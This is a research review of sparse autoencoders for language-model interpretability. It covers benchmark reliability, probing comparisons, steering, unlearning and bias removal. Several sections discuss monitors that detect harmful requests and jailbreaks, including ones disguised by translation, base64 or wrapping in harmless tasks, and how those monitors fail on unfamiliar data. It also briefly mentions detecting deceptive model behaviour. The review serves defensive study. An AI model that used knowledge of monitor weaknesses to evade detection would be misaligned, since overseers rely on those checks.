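Researchers usually compare new SAE designs with SAEBench, a public suite of tests that includes label scoring, sparse probing and RAVEL. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited these and three others:

- **sae-probes** is a larger version of sparse probing. It uses 113 datasets from work by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, where the original uses five.
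- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a deliberately biased probe, for example one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It adapts an editing method called SHIFT. The test zeroes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains one probe for each of several classes, such as professions. It zeroes the latents that matter most to one class and measures whether that class's probe suffers more than the others.

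Chanin first ran each test five times on the same public SAE, changing only the random seed. From the spread he worked out how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is likely to be real:

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
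| SCR, zeroing 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, zeroing 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, zeroing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the noise is almost as large as the score.

He then followed four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, through 1.5 billion tokens of training. A sensible measure should rise as an SAE learns. SCR and TPP fell with 500 latents zeroed, which would mean that the SAEs were better before training. SCR also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at its standard setting of 10 latents.

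Small design changes were harder to judge. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants, each with three random seeds, and found that only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants by more than chance would explain. Four of those measured reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL and sae-probes with one or five latents. On several of the remaining 27 scores, including SCR and one-latent sparse probing, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. A researcher who trained each variant once could easily report an improvement that came from the seed.

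A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data from SynthSAEBench and compared their scores with how well they had recovered the true features. Sparse probing did reasonably well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for features that the dictionaries had room to represent, including combinations with one rarer feature. TPP's correlation was about zero at the standard setting of 10 latents. SCR's was 0.65 at that setting but −0.64 with 500 latents, where better dictionaries tended to score worse.

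In a simpler check of SCR, Chanin built a perfect SAE, whose latents were the true features, each with the correct value. SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even at the standard setting. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

The 113-dataset version of probing, sae-probes, held up best overall, but the evidence that it tracks true recovery is indirect because the synthetic check used simpler probing tasks instead of the 113 datasets. Those tasks also became too easy when there were 16 latents to choose from. Nearly every SAE then identified single features with over 99 per cent accuracy, although its average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not run this check on label scores or RAVEL, since both need real language. He also co-authored the benchmark used for comparison, and nobody knows how closely its artificial features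 resemble those of a language model.

### Interpreting a tie with a random control

If a trained SAE and a random control get the same score, either the SAE has learned no more than the control or the measure can't detect what the SAE has learned. Korznikov and colleagues favoured the first explanation in the original version of their study, concluding that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised abstract, they claim only that current metrics are "insufficient to certify" that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and in the revised paper they call this a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

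The weaker conclusion fits the evidence better. Across the two models, trained SAEs scored significantly higher than the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Some of the other comparisons may have missed real differences because each version had only three runs. Probing is especially poor at detecting small differences here. The headline gap of 0.03 between the trained SAE and the best control is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin found necessary to reliably distinguish two single runs, though averaging over three runs lowers that threshold.

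TopK recovered features far better than the other designs on artificial data, but on Gemma its frozen versions scored nearly as well as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was a product of the simplified test. This inference also calls for caution, because if these measures cannot show whether an SAE has found real features, they cannot show that TopK lost its advantage on Gemma.

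An SAE supported only by these scores remains unproven, even if the measures are too insensitive to show what it learned. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes short training runs in which reconstruction seemed to have settled while decoders from different seeds agreed almost no better than random dictionaries would. Longer training increased the agreement. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three controls alongside any new design and reporting the gap between the design and each control on every measure. A large gap would be better evidence of learning than a high score alone.

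These problems affect evidence about particular latents less than they affect an average over a dictionary. For example, removing the Arabic latent made Bricken and colleagues' model worse at predicting Arabic. A random network could also have a latent for Arabic script, since the script is visible in the tokens, but the network can't predict Arabic to begin with, so removing the latent couldn't damage that ability.

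## Comparisons with linear probes

A random control can show whether an SAE learned anything from training, but someone deciding whether to use an SAE to detect a known property needs to know whether it beats a linear probe on the raw activations. If the latents represent the right concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should need fewer labelled examples and perform better when the test data differ from the training data.

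An idealised case shows why a probe on SAE latents might need fewer examples. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so an ordinary probe has 3,584 weights to set, and infinitely many settings can fit 20 labelled examples perfectly. Suppose that one latent in a dictionary of 131,072 matches the property exactly, while each of the others fires on a random half of the examples. With 10 examples, about 131,072 / 2¹⁰ = 128 of the wrong latents would match every label by chance. With 20, the expected number is 0.125, so the right latent would usually be the only one that matched. A probe that used this latent alone would also work on new data, because it would not depend on incidental features such as place names or formatting.

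An SAE computes its latents from the model's activations, so the latents can't contain information that the activations lack. With enough labelled examples, a good classifier trained on the raw activations should do at least as well as one trained on the latents. An SAE can therefore help only by putting the information in a form that is easier to learn from, which should matter most when labels are few, noisy or unrepresentative.

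### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this prediction on 113 yes-or-no datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and telling whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and took the layer 20 activation at the last token.

Each SAE probe was a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, fitted to the values of the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples. The probes on raw activations used five methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

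Their main comparison, which they call the "quiver of arrows", imitates a practitioner choosing between methods. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this first with only the five raw-activation methods, then with SAE probes added. Choosing by test score would have favored methods that scored well by luck. If two methods both have a true AUC of 0.90, and their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the higher of the two scores averages about 0.911. Adding the second method would therefore appear to help even though it is no better than the first.

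With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. This was no great surprise, since a dense probe has little need of help in those conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the task harder in four ways:

| Condition | What they changed | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | All methods, with and without SAE probes |
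| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent of examples positive | All methods, with and without SAE probes |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression and one SAE probe |
| Shifted test data | Other languages, altered names or harder examples | Logistic regression and one SAE probe |

Kantamneni and colleagues compared only two methods in the last two conditions because the validation data there no longer resemble the test data and so are a poor basis for choosing a method.

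SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain at any level of data scarcity, imbalance or noise. The selection procedure chose them on up to 40 datasets at some settings, but with very few training examples this was mostly because several methods had perfect validation scores and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAEs. Logistic regression did better on average on the eight datasets with shifted test data, where the SAE was expected to help most. The results for standard conditions, scarce data, imbalance and noise held up on Llama 3.1 8B, but Kantamneni and colleagues did not repeat the shifted-data test on that model.

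Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the raw-activation methods did best there, which could favour those methods. But they also chose the SAEs' settings partly based on test scores, which slightly favours the SAEs. Adding several SAE probes makes it more likely that the procedure picks one that did well on the validation data by luck, although the best SAE probe still did worse on average than the best raw-activation method when they compared the two directly. Probing improved slightly with newer SAE designs across the eight tested on Gemma 2 2B, but the trend was not statistically significant.

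Ranking latents one at a time could also miss a good combination. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, searched more thoroughly for latents that detect whether a question is answerable. They built up sets one latent at a time, trying each of the 500 best single latents with each of the 50 best sets from the previous step, or up to 25,000 combinations per step. They also report that probes on the residual stream outperformed SAE features, although this result covers only one concept.

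### The "living room" latent

On one of the shifted datasets, a latent that seemed to match the task classified poorly. The task was to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". In a dictionary of 131,000 latents, Kantamneni and colleagues found one whose automatic label was about mentions of living rooms or parlours. Used alone as a classifier, it had an AUC of 0.99 on English test sentences but 0.64 on sentences translated into French, which is not far above chance.

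They then had a language model translate "living room" into 15 languages and measured the latent's response. It responded more strongly to the English phrase than to any translation, and it did not fire on the French one. Its label included the concept but not the language, and the English data alone could not have shown the latent's dependence on language.

Some latents respond to the same concept across languages, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The Gemma dictionary may have other latents that fire on French text about living rooms, in which case the concept would be split by language. But training a probe on English examples would provide no basis for selecting a latent that fires only on French.

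Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether SAE probes were failing because they relied on irrelevant latents. For three of the shifted datasets, they took the eight latents with the largest average differences, had one language model label them and had another rank the labels by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 for the living room task and by 0.052 for a task about matching questions with answers. The third task, recognising politicians, needed all eight. These gains are small compared with a drop from 0.99 to 0.64, so irrelevant latents explain little of the failure.

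The labels were not a reliable guide either. The latent that did best on the French sentences had an AUC of 0.65. Its label was about laboratory equipment, and the language model had ranked it last. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the label may be poor or that the French test set may have some quirk.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues chose a task closer to what a developer might want to monitor, which was detecting when a user asks for help with something harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, again at layer 20. A prompt counted as harmful based on what it asked for, whether or not the model refused. Harmful requests therefore still counted when they included a successful jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's refusals).

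The training set had 4,046 examples, drawn from one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 examples from different sources. Smith and colleagues made both sets harder by adding jailbreaks to some harmful requests and by wrapping some alarming text in a harmless task, such as counting its words. They used certain jailbreaks and harmless tasks only in the out-of-distribution set, so a probe could not succeed there just by memorising those in the training set.

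The researchers expected a linear probe to do better on familiar data and SAE probes to do better on new, out-of-distribution jailbreaks. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. The best single latent was much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes with around 20 latents fit the training data and were nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind. But on the out-of-distribution set they were distinctly worse than the linear probe, contrary to the prediction.

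The SAEs may have trailed the linear probe partly because of the text they were trained on. The public Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own replies. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned them on real chat data, which closed about half of the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about as well. Resetting some latents before fine-tuning, or adding the probe's own prompts to the data, made no clear difference.

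They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of on a handful of latents. Such a probe can draw on every active latent at once, so its results show what is lost even without a limit on the number of latents. The table gives the drop in AUC compared with a probe on the original activations:

| SAE | Same kind of data | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
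| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On unfamiliar data, the probe on the original activations has an AUC of 0.999, which means it wrongly ranks about one in 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The probe on the SAE's reconstruction has an AUC of 0.951 and gets about one in 20 wrong. The part of the activation that the SAE failed to reproduce therefore seems to have mattered for recognising harmful intent. The loss was almost invisible on familiar data, so testing only on that data would have suggested that the SAE had kept nearly everything.

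### Possible explanations and Google DeepMind's decision

Smith and colleagues offered four possible explanations for the poor results on new data:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts. In that case, even a perfect SAE would not let a sparse probe capture it.
- The basic concepts may exist in the model, but the SAE may have learned them imprecisely.
- Some of the directions the probe needs may be missing from the dictionary.
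- The dictionary may represent misleading patterns in the training data as well as it represents the real signal, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real signal.

They suspected a mixture of causes. The drop in probe performance on reconstructions is good evidence for missing directions, and so is the improvement from chat data, which presumably let the SAE learn more about chat. The living room latent shows an imprecise concept, at least for someone who wants a detector that works in any language. The evidence for misleading patterns as the main cause is weaker, because removing irrelevant latents helped Kantamneni and colleagues only slightly. Smith and colleagues had also used latents to find and remove such patterns from their own data before training probes, which probably helped the linear probe too.

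The hardest possibility to judge is that harmful intent is not a simple concept. What counts as harmful depends partly on the labelers' values, so the model may have no single feature for it. Yet the linear probe found a direction that worked on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which would be surprising if the labels were arbitrary. That direction could still be a blend of many features, each with a small weight. A dense probe can easily represent such a blend, but a probe limited to 20 latents can't.

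After these results, the Google DeepMind team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that the probing results alone would not have been enough for this decision. They also cited other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, including Apollo Research's finding that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. They argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat other methods. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs.

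Despite the decision, Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and they encouraged work on specific faults such as absorption. Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, a successor to the public collection used in these tests.

### Positive results and pooling

Several studies have found an advantage for SAE probes. Most of them used pooling, which combines information from all the tokens in a text instead of reading only the last one. In max-pooling, for example, a latent's score for a text is its highest value on any token. Pooling helps when the evidence is in the middle of a long prompt and the model has not carried it forward to the last token.

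In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. They trained on synthetic prompts, using an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet. With max-pooling, classifiers on SAE latents did as well as or slightly better than classifiers on raw activations when the test prompts were also synthetic. On a dataset of human-written prompts, the classifiers on raw activations did slightly better.

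Bricken, Marcus and colleagues got their most striking result on synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into base64. The classifier on latents had an AUC of 0.96 on these prompts, compared with 0.90 for the classifier on raw activations. The raw-activation classifier also classified a harmless question about pneumonia differently when it was written in text-message shorthand, while the latent-based classifier classified both versions correctly. SAEs were supposed to provide this kind of generalisation. But the researchers had trained the SAE on a mixture with a large excess of biology data, which may have given it unusually good latents for this subject. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

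Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported a more general advantage. They tested Gemma 2 models on detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in five languages. For each text, they summed each latent's values over all tokens and recorded only whether the total was above 1. A logistic regression on these yes-or-no values often beat both a probe on the last token's activation and a classifier based on word counts. Because the latent probe used the whole text and the activation probe used only one token, the comparison does not separate the benefit of the SAE from the benefit of pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a similar yes-or-no threshold on max-pooled latents made their probes worse.

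Taking the maximum of raw activations across tokens can lose information that doing the same with SAE latents keeps. Suppose a concept is present only when a single token has high values in both of two dimensions. One text has a token with the activation (1, 1), so it contains the concept. Another has two tokens, with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it does not. Taking the maximum of each dimension gives (1, 1) for both texts, so a probe on the pooled activations can't distinguish them. An SAE latent that points along (1, 1)/√2 and fires above a threshold of 1 scores each token before pooling, so its maximum is 1.41 for the first text and 0 for the second.

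A probe can do this too, without a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues trained attention-pooled probes, which use two learned vectors, q and v:

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The vector v sets the direction the probe measures, and q determines how much each token counts. In the example above, if v is (1, 1)/√2, the texts score 1.41 and 0.71, so the probe can distinguish them.

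SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baseline on 2.2 per cent of datasets, and max-pooling the latents raised this to 19.6 per cent. Kantamneni and colleagues then added attention-pooled probes to the baselines and used validation data to choose between pooled and last-token methods for both the SAE probes and the baselines. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7 per cent. They describe a sample of 60 datasets, but their detailed results list 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the stronger baseline removed about five of the nine wins.

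On six of the listed datasets, the best SAE probe beat last-token logistic regression by more than 0.02. The attention-pooled probe came out ahead on three of them:

| Task | Logistic regression, last token | Best SAE probe | Attention-pooled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Sad tweets | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.777 |
| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
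| Entertainment news | 0.951 | 0.973 | 0.965 |
| Digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |

Much of the apparent advantage of SAEs came from using more of the text, although they still did slightly better on a few datasets. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier.

SAEs did somewhat better in an OpenAI study, *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025). Tillman and Mossing trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on GPT-4o and compared ways of detecting harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token probes on most of these tasks. The exception was sentiment with little training data, where much of the signal is probably already at the last token and pooling adds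 noise. Max-pooling raw activations did not help, which fits the two-token example. The paper does not report results for an attention-pooled probe.

Tillman and Mossing also tested another strong alternative, which they call prompted probing. They added a question after the text, such as whether it contained violence, then ran the model and trained a linear probe on the last activation. The question leads the model to gather the relevant information at that point. Prompted probing needed the least training data overall, and with plenty of data it performed about as well as the SAE probes. Adding an SAE did not substantially improve it. However, the model must process the text again with the question attached, whereas an SAE probe can reuse activations the model has already computed. Tillman and Mossing therefore recommend prompted probing where the extra computation is practical, and SAE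 probes where it isn't but the resources to train an SAE are available.

Their tests on shifted data agree better with the Google DeepMind result than with Anthropic's. They trained the harassment and violence detectors on English and tested them on other languages, and also trained them on one text format and tested them on another. In two of the four cases, the SAE probe did worse on the shifted data than an ordinary last-token probe that had done equally well on familiar data. It did particularly poorly when moved from English to other languages. Anthropic's classifier had worked well on translated prompts, so success across languages may depend on the dictionary's training data and on the subject. Neither study varied those factors in a way that could test this.

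### Whether a supervised probe is a fair rival

Defenders of SAEs can object that these comparisons favor probes, which are trained on labels for the task being tested. An SAE that does worse than a probe on such a task may still be a good general tool, especially for finding patterns that nobody knew to label.

The SAE probes had the same labels as the probes they were compared with. Researchers used the labels to choose and weight latents, so the comparison was between two descriptions of the same activations, with equal supervision. Smith and colleagues chose to test generalisation to new jailbreaks because they expected a sparse probe to be better at it.

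The objection is stronger when an SAE's loss to a linear probe is used to judge the latents themselves. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a slight advantage. Smith and colleagues were less sure in hindsight that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. A dense probe may do well by combining many true features, and regularisation, the usual penalty on large weights, already limits how much it fits noise. So the results are stronger evidence against using current SAEs as detectors than against the idea that latents correspond to real features.

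A language model can classify text without the labelled examples needed to train a probe. Tillman and Mossing found that asking GPT-4o whether a text contained harassment or violence was a strong baseline. They thought their figures probably understated its performance, because they put little effort into the wording of the prompt and did not let the model reason before answering. Trained probes could beat it given enough labelled data, and by a wide margin at detecting false answers.

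Without labelled data, a user would have to choose SAE latents by their automatic descriptions, which can fail even when the dictionary has a suitable latent. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUC of 0.989. Its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

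## Comparisons on steering, unlearning and editing

SAEs seem to have an advantage over probes when the aim is to change what a model does. Each latent has a decoder direction, so someone who finds the right latent can try to use it to make the model write about a concept, stop it from using a piece of knowledge, or remove an unwanted influence on its answers. The Golden Gate demonstration showed that this can work, but it included no comparison with simpler methods.

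### How steering works

The simplest way to steer with a latent is to add its decoder direction d, multiplied by a chosen strength α, to the activation x at one layer while the model writes:

x′ = x + αd

Clamping the latent at α instead replaces its normal value z, which gives

x′ = x + (α − z)d

If the researcher adds the SAE's reconstruction error back, clamping a latent changes the activation only along that latent's decoder direction, d. For example, if the latent has a value of 3 on some token, clamping it to 30 adds 27d. On tokens where the latent is inactive, clamping it to 30 is the same as adding 30d.

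Difference-in-means (DiffMean) also steers by adding a vector to the model's activations, but it computes that vector from labelled examples, as the average activation on text that contains a concept minus the average on text that does not. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it on responses that contain the concept. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains only small matrices, which it adds to the existing weights. The simplest alternative is a prompt that tells the model to include the concept.

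### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. It took 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for Gemma Scope latents. The SAE method used the latent that each label described. The trained methods had up to 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

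In the detection task, each method had to tell whether a passage contained the concept. Some of the test passages used a related word in a different sense. In the steering task, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept (C), addressed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

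score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a 0 on any of the three gives 0. A method therefore can't win by making the model repeat one word. For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on five instructions and tested it on five others. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
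|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B only, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
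| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting steered best, especially on the larger model, where it scored about 1.07 and no other method exceeded 0.78. DiffMean beat the SAE latents chosen by their labels on average, but on individual concepts it won only 59 per cent of the comparisons, counting ties as half. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs, so a direction that separates two sets of examples well does not necessarily make the model write about the difference.

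The detection scores are probably too high for every trained method. Classifiers that only counted words did nearly as well as the probes, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical quirks in text written by language models.

Taking the concepts from SAE labels should ensure that the dictionary has a latent for each one, but a wrong label puts only the SAE at a disadvantage. The other methods learn from examples that fit the label, while the SAE steers with a latent that represents something else. Wu and colleagues thought that poor labels explained at least part of the SAEs' low scores.

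### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that many latents detect a concept without making the model produce it. They tested this with two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction favours most. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activations that fall on those tokens. For the output score, they amplified the latent while the model read "In my experience," and looked at which token came next:

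P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the latent amplified − P without

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, r is that token's rank, and V is the vocabulary size. If amplifying a latent raises the probability of one of its tokens from almost zero to 0.8, making it the top-ranked token, the output score is about 0.8.

One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model write "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

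Few of the 6,800 randomly chosen latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between. Arad and colleagues found that keeping only latents with high output scores roughly doubled how often steered text contained the expected tokens. This is weak support for the method, because the output score already measures whether a latent promotes those tokens.

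AxBench is a more independent test, because its judge rates the concept in the label. The table compares the results on Gemma 2 9B with those of Wu and colleagues:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues measured, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
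| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it was present before they selected any latents. They used a different judge and sampled different instructions, and the unselected latents already scored well above the published figures. Selection then raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31.

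The comparison with other methods is also uneven. Arad and colleagues drop a concept from the average when its latent has a low output score, whereas the scores for DiffMean, LoRA and prompting cover all 500 concepts. Some of the dropped concepts may be hard to steer towards with any method. The higher average doesn't help a user who wants one of those concepts.

### Whether interpretable dictionaries steer better

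In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. If so, researchers could choose an SAE for steering by its interpretability score. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE on how well automatic labels predicted its latents' activity, then on AxBench-style steering with 100 of its latents.

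The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50. It was absent or slightly negative, and not statistically significant, for L0 values of about 520 and 820.

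Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much they changed the model's confidence. They amplified each latent and measured

change = ln(top token's probability before) − ln(top token's probability after)

If the most likely token has a probability of 0.2 before and 0.8 after, the change is −1.39. Among latents chosen for large changes in either direction, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. Of the five designs, only TopK still showed a clear correlation.

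Both scores are averages for a whole SAE, so the study shows that interpretability is a poor guide to choosing an SAE. It does not test whether a well-labelled latent steers better than a badly labelled one in the same SAE.

Selecting latents with Wang and colleagues' method gave steering scores 41, 37 and 13 per cent higher on the three models than selecting them by output score, although the output score did better for some SAE designs. The 52.52 per cent improvement they report is the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' improvements over unselected latents. Their method may have had an advantage because they evaluated several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

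### Choosing latents with labelled data

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) made a stronger claim in the full title of *Steering LLMs?*, which says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired, then looked for the tag that this share predicted best.

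Their matching score is a version of F1 that assumes every tag applies to one post in 1,000, so false positives lower it heavily. A latent that picks out 60 per cent of the baseball posts scores 0.46 if it also picks out 0.1 per cent of other posts, but only 0.10 if it picks out 1 per cent of them. They removed rare tags and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

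On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, and far better than the published scores for DiffMean and linear probes. But Jørgensen and Hansen did not run any of those methods on their own concepts. Their tags may be easier than Neuronpedia's labels, since prompting also scored higher on the tags and still beat the SAEs. They could have made the test fairer by using the same tagged posts to compute a DiffMean vector for each topic.

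The selected latents steered better than random ones, even when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels. Dropping the output score from the selection reduced performance only modestly, so latents that matched a tag closely also tended to influence the output. But the method needs labelled data, and avoiding that need is one of the main attractions of SAEs. It also steered Llama 3.1 8B poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model and think this makes it more useful in research than in products.

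### Removing knowledge

Unlearning is meant to stop a model from using a particular body of knowledge while leaving the rest intact. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two small Gemma models, using biology questions from a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Intervening on some individual biology latents could make the model fail a subset of the questions with few side effects outside biology.

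Setting the latents to zero was ineffective, so Farrell and colleagues had to clamp them to negative values. In the clamping formula, setting a latent to zero removes only its own contribution, zd. If other latents or the reconstruction error carry some of the same information, the model can still use it. A negative value subtracts more than the latent contributed, which may disrupt the model's other computations.

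Using several latents at once removed more topics, but the side effects were similar to or larger than those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, an existing fine-tuning method. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve before the approach could compete. Researchers have continued to work on it in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

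### Suppressing regular expressions in code

SAEs did better at the narrower task of stopping a model from using regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) when it writes code. Karvonen, Pai and colleagues reported this in December 2024 in *Sieve*, a post on the Tilde Research blog. The model page for Tilde Research's *sieve coding* describes SAEs trained for the purpose using Llama 3.1 8B and a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions. Training took only about nine hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. Wu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the SAEs offered the best available trade-off between suppressing the unwanted behaviour and preserving the model's other abilities.

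A program could instead check the output and have the model rewrite any line that contains a regular expression. But by then the model may have left out imports and variables that another solution needs, so the program would have to discard a larger block of code.

*Sam Marks's Shortform* gives two reasons for the SAEs' success. A probe would need examples that isolate the use of regular expressions, which were hard to collect, and the SAE latents allowed finer control with fewer side effects. The first reason surprised Marks, because the examples seemed more annoying than impossible to produce. He guessed that someone skilled at generating synthetic data could produce them. If so, the case shows that SAEs can save work, but it is weaker evidence that they can do something a probe cannot.

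### Removing a classifier's reliance on gender

In some tasks, the training data cannot be used to separate the wanted signal from the unwanted one. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built such a case from professional biographies. They trained a classifier to recognise a person's profession from a language model's activations, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. If every nurse in the data is a woman and every professor is a man, for example, the labels "nurse" and "woman" apply to the same people, and the classifier has no basis for learning one rather than the other, however long it trains on these examples.

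SHIFT, a method from Marks and colleagues, finds the latents that most influence a classifier. A person then reads examples of each and judges which latents are irrelevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. Setting these latents to zero removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender.

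SHIFT matched a baseline that zeroed the 55 latents that contributed most to predicting gender on a balanced dataset, where gender and profession were independent. Choosing those latents requires labels that SHIFT does without. This is good evidence that people can read latents well enough to make a useful edit, but it comes from one fairly simple task, and gender is an easy concept to recognise. Someone who suspected the problem in advance could also collect biographies with separate gender labels and use another method.

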